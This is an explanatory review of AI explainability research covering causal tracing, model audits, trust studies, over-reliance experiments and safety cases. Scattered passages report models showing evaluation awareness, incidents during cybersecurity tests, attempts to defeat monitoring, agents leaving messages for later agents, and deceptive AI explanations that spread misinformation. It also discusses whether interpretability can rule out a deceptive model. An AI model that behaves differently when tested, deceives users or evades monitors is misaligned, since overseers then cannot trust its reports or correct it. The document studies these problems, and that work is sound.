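Each grade runs from 0 to 2. An output that gets 2 for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 0.5 for fluency scores 1.0, although its average grade is 1.5. A method therefore scores badly if it forces a concept into the text at the expense of fluency or the instruction. Developers need a similar standard for repairs, since a model that stops cheating but can no longer write working code is of little use. AxBench tested fairly small models, so its results don't show how steering compares on the largest ones.

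Model editing makes a permanent change to a few of a network's weights. It seems natural to find where a model stores a fact and edit it there. To find the place, researchers use a method called causal tracing. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and add random noise to its representation of "Space Needle", so that it becomes less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restore the original activations at one layer and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

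effect = P(Seattle, noise added, layer restored) − P(Seattle, noise added)

A large tracing effect at a layer suggests that the layer carries the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether that layer was also the best one to edit. They report that tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer to edit. They could often change a fact by editing layers where tracing had found little sign of it.

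Tracing shows where information passes on its way to the output, but this may not be where a change would override that information without damaging anything else. Later work on Mythos Preview found a similar problem: the patterns active during a bad action did not reliably show how to prevent it. Even with good evidence for the cause of a fault, a developer still has to try several repairs and test each one on the original fault, related cases and the model's general abilities.

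### Companies auditing their own models

Almost all the findings about Claude come from Anthropic, the company that makes and sells it. Anthropic decides which behaviours to investigate and which cases to publish. It has published several embarrassing findings, but outsiders can't tell how many investigations ended without an answer, so they can't work out how often these methods succeed.

External testers mostly see how a model behaves. The AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research. It found none, but warned that evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, complicated the result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related risks, also received early versions. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so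 often. Anthropic could continue testing by suppressing evaluation awareness inside the model, which requires access to its activations.

Some outside reviews examine only the documents and do not test the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reports are.

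Explanations also played a limited role in the published release decisions. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because tests had shown it was skilled at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

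Outsiders can't check what Anthropic found inside Claude, but they can test whether the methods work on models whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained natural language autoencoders for several open models. The main training for one of these, on a 27-billion-parameter model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, which is within reach of many research groups.

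## Do explanations increase trust and adoption?

Most people who use an AI system will never test it themselves, so they decide whether to rely on it partly based on what its maker tells them, which may include explanations. Supporters of explanations argue that people who understand a system will trust it and therefore use it. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments on this, but they often measured different things and called them all trust.

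### Four things that studies merge

Suppose a company offers a hospital a system for detecting pneumonia. If a radiologist says in a questionnaire that the system seems reliable, that is stated trust. The radiologist may also intend to use it. Actual use means the hospital adopts the system and the radiologist follows its advice on real patients. Whether the system deserves trust depends on how well it works, not on what people think of it.

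Trust and adoption do not always occur together. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. They may also trust a system that performs badly, or trust one because it tends to agree with them.

Measuring actual use takes more work than measuring stated trust and intention with a questionnaire. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes a game about selling lemonade in which players could take recommendations from an adviser. The researchers tracked whether players took the advice, whether they let the adviser decide on autopilot, and whether they would pay for it.

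Most research on explanations provides little evidence about adoption. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments and found that about as many measured intention to use a system as measured acceptance of its advice. Most experiments took place online, and only a few in workplaces or other field settings. Many used mock-ups instead of working AI, so participants could accept the system's advice but could not adopt it.

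Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments that objectively measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Only 22 of their 729 search results qualified, and 20 of those tested novices.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mainly of systems other than generative AI. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this "moderate" in their summary, but it is weak by the scale they use in their results.

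Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other:

0.196² ≈ 0.04

Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the differences in trust. To put it another way, suppose explainability and trust both follow bell curves. Among people whose system is more explainable than the typical one, the share with above-typical trust is

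1/2 + arcsin(0.196)/π ≈ 56%

compared with 44% among everyone else. The relationship is almost certainly real, but a company that added explanations in the hope of winning over doubtful customers should expect a modest effect.

The studies' results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in most settings could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. Some experiments find much larger effects. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) describes a loan-approval task in which average trust ratings rose from 2.98 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones, a gap nearly twice the typical spread between participants.

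Individual studies suggest factors that may strengthen or weaken the relationship, though Atf and Lewis did not test them. One is expertise. In the loan task, explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust depended more on which AI system they were using. Another is the system's accuracy. Reinhard and colleagues found that explanations of systems with low or medium accuracy either left trust unchanged or reduced it. Who made the system may also matter. In a Vienna project that Atf and Lewis describe, residents trusted a tool that showed them their carbon footprints largely because researchers had built it and not a company. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference.

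A positive correlation between explanations and trust doesn't show that the trust is deserved. Adding a post hoc explanation doesn't change the model, so trust can rise without any improvement in the system. For example, one X-ray system might be right 95% of the time and another 60%. If the same style of heatmap raises trust in both by one point, a study will find that explanations increase trust, even though the second system deserves little of it.

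To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers have to vary the quality of the system and check whether trust changes with it, which many don't do. In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, an experiment with 120 people, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues found that well-written explanations increased trust in a tool that highlights suspicious formulas. Every formula it highlighted really was faulty, so the trust was reasonable, but the experiment can't show whether users would have trusted false alarms just as much.

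### Adoption at work and in medicine

The most direct workplace evidence counts against the claim that explanations increase adoption. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company that compared employees' use of a model they could interpret with their use of one they could not. Employees were more likely to accept advice from the model they could not interpret, according to Sara Brown's account for MIT Sloan. Brown adds that people's view of a recommendation depends on what they know about how the model works and how it was created. The experiment covered only one company, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but the employees were doing their own jobs.

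*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports another test, at a public employment agency in Europe. Counsellors at six job centres used a model that rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six features that contributed most to the rating, according to SHAP. Counsellors could keep or override the model's rating, and then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5.

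The counsellors had to run the model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations lead people to adopt a model. Wan and colleagues used the counsellors' decisions to infer which features the counsellors already considered important. When the explanation listed those features, the counsellors became relatively more confident. Agreement with a counsellor's existing beliefs is poor evidence that a prediction is right, because the model and the counsellor may share a mistake. A counsellor who sees "aged 56 or over" on the list may also wrongly take it as proof that age causes long unemployment.

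Online experiments that measure behaviour have had mixed results. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave a single value, such as an income that would get a loan approved, with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges made people rely on the system significantly more than no explanation did, and this effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features.

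*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that explanations attached to specific code changes significantly raised trust scores on a questionnaire. A software company would also want to know whether its programmers accepted more of the AI's suggestions.

The evidence from medicine is thinner. Reinhard and colleagues describe two studies. In a 2023 study of AI treatment recommendations, explanations usefully complemented the advice. In a 2022 experiment on a clinical system, explanations did not significantly change people's confidence, and the experiment could not confirm earlier findings that explanations increase the intention to use a system. Neither study tracked whether hospitals bought a system or kept using it. The claim that explanations lead hospitals to adopt AI is therefore based mostly on what people say they would do.

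Explanations may not be necessary for adoption. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI answers to health questions, cites earlier studies in which people trusted an algorithm's recommendations without learning how it worked.

### Explanations that contain no information

In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library's copying machine to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the person said "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if the person said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

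In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether software could have the same effect. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's age, weight and height to work out her calorie needs. The other ten saw "placebic" explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

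Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Nine of the ten with empty explanations agreed, as did all ten with real ones, and more people agreed strongly when the explanations were real. Explanations also changed what people chose. The app recommended a salad for lunch, which the mother was known to dislike. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, but nobody in the group without them did.

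These groups are very small, and a difference of zero versus four would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also included a promise that users would "reach the best result" by following the recommendation, which may have persuaded people more than the word "because". Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments compare real explanations with empty ones, as drug trials compare a medicine with a placebo. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether trust rose because of what an explanation contained or just because there was one.

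Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found that stated trust and behaviour may even move in opposite directions. They asked 80 people to judge whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right only half the time. Half the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT wrote around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Among those who completed a trust questionnaire, people who had read the false explanations reported slightly more trust (a median of −0.22, against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). But 7 of the 40 people with explanations ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with 10 of the 40 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, and nobody noticed that the AI was supposed to have no information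 about it.

Language models can produce explanations in any quantity. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with only a statement such as "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

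Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The models held better information than their explanations conveyed. The probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read its ordinary explanations managed about 0.6. The researchers then simulated a system that chooses its wording from that probability, p:

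- "I am not sure" if p is below a lower threshold
- "I am somewhat sure" if p is between the two thresholds
- "I am sure" if p is above the upper threshold

People's estimates became more accurate, so a few honest words about uncertainty did more good than a hundred words of argument.

Those models are old, but later work raises a related concern. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanation more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant who distrusted the AI "had to check what it claimed". Both correlations are fairly small, and they don't show whether trust caused people to use the evidence less.

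*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a model's account of its own answer is not a real explanation, and that presenting it as one is a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users. GPT-6 Astra's misleading reasoning on health questions supports part of this argument. The danger is greater if someone intends to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive systems that give explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation.

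### When an explanation lowers trust

Supporters can reply that a good explanation should make people trust a bad system less. Students trusted the wolf and husky classifier less once they saw that it relied on snow. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found in a single experiment that some explanations lowered people's trust in a bad system while others raised it.

Researchers built a model that predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The model used race and gender, which the law students in the study had said it should not use, and ignored previous jail time and failures to appear in court, which they had said it should use. The researchers then showed 41 students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

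| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two expected factors | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four factors | 70% |
| An explanation with the two expected factors but not race or gender | 88% |

There were only about ten students in each group, but the differences are very large. The model was the same throughout, and each explanation matched between 97% and 99% of its predictions. A high match is no protection because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose an acceptable input x₁ and a forbidden input x₂ always have the same value:

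model: predict 1 if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: predict 1 if x₁ ≥ 0

The explanation matches every prediction and still names the wrong input.

An explanation can therefore reduce misplaced trust if it reveals the bad reason and the reader recognises it as bad. In the bail experiment, the students had already named race and gender as unacceptable. Recognition is harder when a model discriminates through a stand-in, such as a postcode closely linked to race. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), when a system used a protected characteristic directly, explanations alone made people less likely to feel that it worked well, though most other trust ratings did not change. When the system used a stand-in, trust changed more often if the researchers also disclosed the bias and the link between the stand-in and the characteristic.

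Trust can also fall when it shouldn't. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to humans. People who saw the explanations that made less sense underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of how well they had seen it perform. A hospital could reject a good system because its explanations made little sense to the staff.

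### Selling a system and checking it

A company that sells an AI system benefits when customers trust it, but customers benefit from learning about its faults, and the same explanation often has to serve both purposes. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) describes this conflict in apps that assess medical symptoms. The explanation is meant to win enough trust for users to follow the app's advice on where to seek care, which reduces the load on the health system, but users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

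Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", where a company presents selected facts to make people trust it, and "trust empowerment", where it gives people everything relevant and lets them decide. A company can do the first without meaning to deceive anyone. If the maker of the bail model had tried all three explanations on customers and kept the most popular, it would have chosen one that hid the model's use of race and gender. Checking how well each explanation matched the model would not have exposed the problem, because all three scored nearly the same.

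Customer trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality when the seller chooses the explanation. A buyer or regulator could ask the seller to repeat a trust study with a deliberately faulty version of the system. If people trust the faulty version as much as the real one, the explanation doesn't help anyone check the system, though it may still increase sales.

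## Do explanations help users catch a system's mistakes?

Even a trustworthy system will sometimes be wrong, and the user is often the last person who can stop a mistake. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Researchers have to measure both, since a user can avoid all over-reliance by rejecting every piece of advice.

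Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and gets 80 right. Three users see its answers before giving their own.

| User | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all the advice | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows 90% of it, at random | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Follows it selectively | 76 | 4 | 92 |

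The second user catches two mistakes but throws away eight right answers, and so does worse than someone who accepts everything. If an explanation persuaded this user to accept everything, accuracy would rise from 74% to 80%, although the user would no longer catch any mistakes. More generally, let a be the system's accuracy, and suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount x. The user's accuracy then changes by

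a·x − (1 − a)·x = (2a − 1)·x

If users accept ten percentage points more of the system's answers, their accuracy rises by six points when the system is right 80% of the time, but doesn't change when it is right 50% of the time. So when an experiment reports only overall accuracy, an increase may mean only that explanations persuaded users to accept more answers, not that users got better at judging them.

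### Small average gains

The largest summary of these experiments appeared in the Journal of Decision Systems. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options (XAI stands for explainable AI). One comparison, with 4,589 participants, set people who had AI advice and explanations against people who had no help. The other, with 7,706 participants, set them against people who had AI advice alone. Haag measured the effect as

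(average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation

Most of the benefit of giving people advice with explanations comes from the advice. The combination improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with advice alone. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average person given both does better than about 70% of unaided people and about 54% of people given advice alone, where 50% would mean no difference.

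Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in assigning people to groups or reporting results distorted its findings. In the comparison with advice alone, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

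An earlier summary, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered only nine articles and also produced an estimate of 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.30. Later studies have narrowed the range without changing the estimate much. The type of explanation didn't make a significant difference either. Haag's estimates were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

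### When the advice is wrong

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. Earlier experiments had mostly used systems much more accurate than the participants, who could raise their scores just by following the system's advice. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with explained advice, while the system alone was right 87% of the time.

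Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online and chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw the system's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short arguments written by human experts for the logic questions.

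On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the system's advice and its confidence, and 88% when the system also explained its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they raised accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped a little when the advice was wrong, possibly because most of the system's mistakes there were already obvious to people.

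The team also tried giving arguments for both answers whenever the system was less sure. People then agreed with the system's advice in those cases less often, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. In each review task, the system was right on 18 of the 25 reviews it was less sure about, so rejecting its answer on all of them would have caused more errors than it prevented.

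In medicine, the worst case is a system that repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment on such systems by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023. The team had 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

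| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about a fifth of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model, but this gain could be due to chance. The plausible range for their benefit is −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so they may have helped somewhat. Even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. Jabbour argues that, to benefit, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

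Specialists reading scans have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### Readable models and unusual cases

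Those explanations were mostly post hoc, so Rudin could reply that users should have had a directly readable model instead. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested such models in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. The simplest version was

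price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Some people saw the formula, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates had to come from seeing the formula.

People who saw this formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its good predictions more closely, though, and they were worse at correcting a bad one. The bad prediction was for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced much too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

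Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more than those who weren't warned, and they did about as well whether or not they saw the formula. Among those who weren't warned, the formula again made people worse at correcting the price.

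However, the formula was useful to the researchers. They could see from it that the model would overvalue bathrooms, so they designed the three-bathroom apartment. A developer could find the fault in the same way before release and add a warning for apartments like this one.

### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest why so many experiments found no benefit. Checking an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. Someone who reads an AI's argument about a passage, for example, still has to read the passage. In their account, people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. Roughly, checking is worthwhile when

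(chance that the advice is wrong) × (value of catching the mistake) > cost of checking

They tested this account on 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance. It did in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, because tracing a line is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze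 also reduced over-reliance.

The same reasoning suggests that users have little incentive to look for the few mistakes a very accurate system makes. If catching a mistake is worth 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents when the system is wrong 20% of the time, but at most half a cent when it is wrong 1% of the time.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case because a wrong route has to cross a wall, which anyone can see. A heatmap on an X-ray contains no such obvious sign when the diagnosis is wrong. It may describe how the model reached its diagnosis without helping the radiologist check it.

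*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two projects that tested whether explanations help people make better decisions. In the first, professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases with a model's score. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method did not improve their decisions. The second project used a simpler document-matching task to simulate matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Explanations from popular methods made people more confident, and most found them helpful, but their decisions got worse.

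The researchers then highlighted the passages that were most similar in the two documents. The highlights contained no information about the model, but people made better decisions with them than with the model's score alone or with the standard explanations. Evidence about the case may help users more than an accurate account of the model.

### Making users think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. To encourage them to think first, others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table gives the share of answers that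 chose the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Think-first designs | 57% | 27% |

Overall scores were almost the same for the two kinds of AI help, but when the AI was wrong, people using the think-first designs were right more than three times as often as people using the other kind. They still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Every group that got AI advice also got explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been better at resisting wrong advice that came without explanations.

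The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. Participants found the think-first designs more complex. These designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

The third apartment experiment gives some further support for thinking first. Participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also changed which earlier estimate people saw while giving their final answer, so thinking first may not fully explain this result.

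### Explanations written by language models

Over-reliance is harder to measure with language models because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, an answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion. Some results still resemble the older ones. In an experiment described in *PaperTrail* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources they could check reduced reliance on the wrong ones. People also treated inconsistencies as a warning sign, but *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that they respond more to whether an answer is consistent than to whether it is correct. They are therefore especially likely to miss a wrong answer that has a consistent explanation.

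*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that both explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. It adds that questions meant to make users reason about an answer can help them spot flawed claims, much as the think-first designs did.

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. In the table, "corrected" means that the person rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

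| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the gain did not come only from persuasion. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The human experts' explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, helped much less.

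The same kind of help did not work on visual puzzles, in which people had to supply the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing a text or heatmap explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, those who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, although the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

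The contrast may arise because the puzzle explanations are harder to check. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the wording of a logic question, but has to turn a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues did not test this. The puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model may matter as much as the task. The LSAT groups had only 20 people each.

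Even the most successful group corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes, although the AI was wrong on 40% of the questions and people had good reason to check.

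## Can explanations show that a high-stakes system is safe?

Users miss many of a system's mistakes, so a hospital or regulator needs good reasons to think the system is safe before anyone relies on it. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms present such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about their strongest models.

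### Where an explanation fits in a safety case

A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. For a pneumonia detector, the main claim might be that five named hospitals can safely use it to decide which X-rays radiologists read first. That could depend on four smaller claims:

- The detector misses fewer than 2% of pneumonia cases at these hospitals.
- It doesn't rely on hospital markers or other shortcuts.
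- Radiologists notice when it is wrong.
- The hospitals will detect a drop in accuracy and stop using it.

Tests on patients support the claim about missed cases, while explanations are mainly relevant to the claim about shortcuts. If attribution scores for thousands of images never highlight a marker, and swapping markers between images doesn't change the predictions, that is good evidence that the detector ignores markers. It is much weaker evidence about "other shortcuts", which include cues nobody has thought of. To find out whether radiologists notice mistakes, researchers have to run experiments with radiologists.

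Anthropic organised its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. The report begins with the ways the model could cause harm, then sets out a method for assessing the risk and presents the evidence, including experience with earlier models. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic clarified a passage about attempts to defeat its monitoring system. The testers had attacked only one key component, so their results provided little evidence about weaknesses elsewhere in the system.

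### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and the result of one test doesn't affect any other. The chance that n tests all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who has seen no failures can ask how high p could be and still give a clean result 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 474,000 if exactly one fails.

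A developer can quickly run 300,000 stored X-rays through a detector, but someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for each. For some systems, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is too high. A chatbot that fails at that rate and has 100 million conversations a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent. 300,000 rewordings of the same 300 questions provide far less evidence than 300,000 different questions. Separate runs of an AI agent may not be independent either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 security test in which one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

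People can check some claims about a model by reading it, without testing it on data. For example, anyone who reads the three-rule model Rudin cites for predicting arrests can see that it never uses race. But finding out how often its predictions are wrong requires data.

### What a clean audit is worth

How reassuring a clean pre-release audit is depends on how likely a fault was to begin with and how often the audit catches one. Let f be the chance of a serious fault before the audit, d the share of such faults the audit catches, and a the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Then

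P(fault, given a clean audit) = f(1 − d) / [ f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a) ]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious fault. An audit that catches 80% of the faulty models misses 20. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound models, it clears the other 855. So 20 of the 875 models it clears, or about 2.3%, are faulty. An audit with the same false-alarm rate that catches only 30% of the faulty models misses 70, so about 7.6% of the models it clears are faulty, compared with 10% before the audit.

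The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting estimate, again with 5% false alarms.

| Chance of a serious fault before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 80% | After a clean audit that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 42.4% |

Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, thinks the audits of Anthropic's Mythos models aren't yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the audit shows. Future models may be more misaligned, more dangerous and better at avoiding detection, so release decisions will depend more on the audit. Redwood's author is unsure whether current methods would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now.

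Nobody knows d for faults that arise on their own, because researchers can measure it only with faults they have planted. In AuditBench, agents found planted behaviours in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If the chance of a fault was 10% before the audit and the false alarm rate was 5%, a clean audit would lower that chance to 5.4% at the first detection rate and 8.3% at the second. The 5% is a guess, because the benchmark didn't measure false alarms. A developer who uses a single number for d in a safety case is assuming that real faults resemble a particular set of planted ones.

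### Ruling out a deceptive model

Showing that a model isn't deceiving its developers is especially hard, because a deceptive model can say whatever they want to hear. Many researchers have hoped that its internal computations would be much harder for it to fake. Neel Nanda once agreed that this made interpretability a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against that view in his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*.

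Nanda criticises people for holding tests of behaviour to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability, which also has serious problems, such as the errors its best tools make. Researchers can find evidence that a model has some deceptive mechanism, but showing that it has none is far harder, since they might have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule one out.

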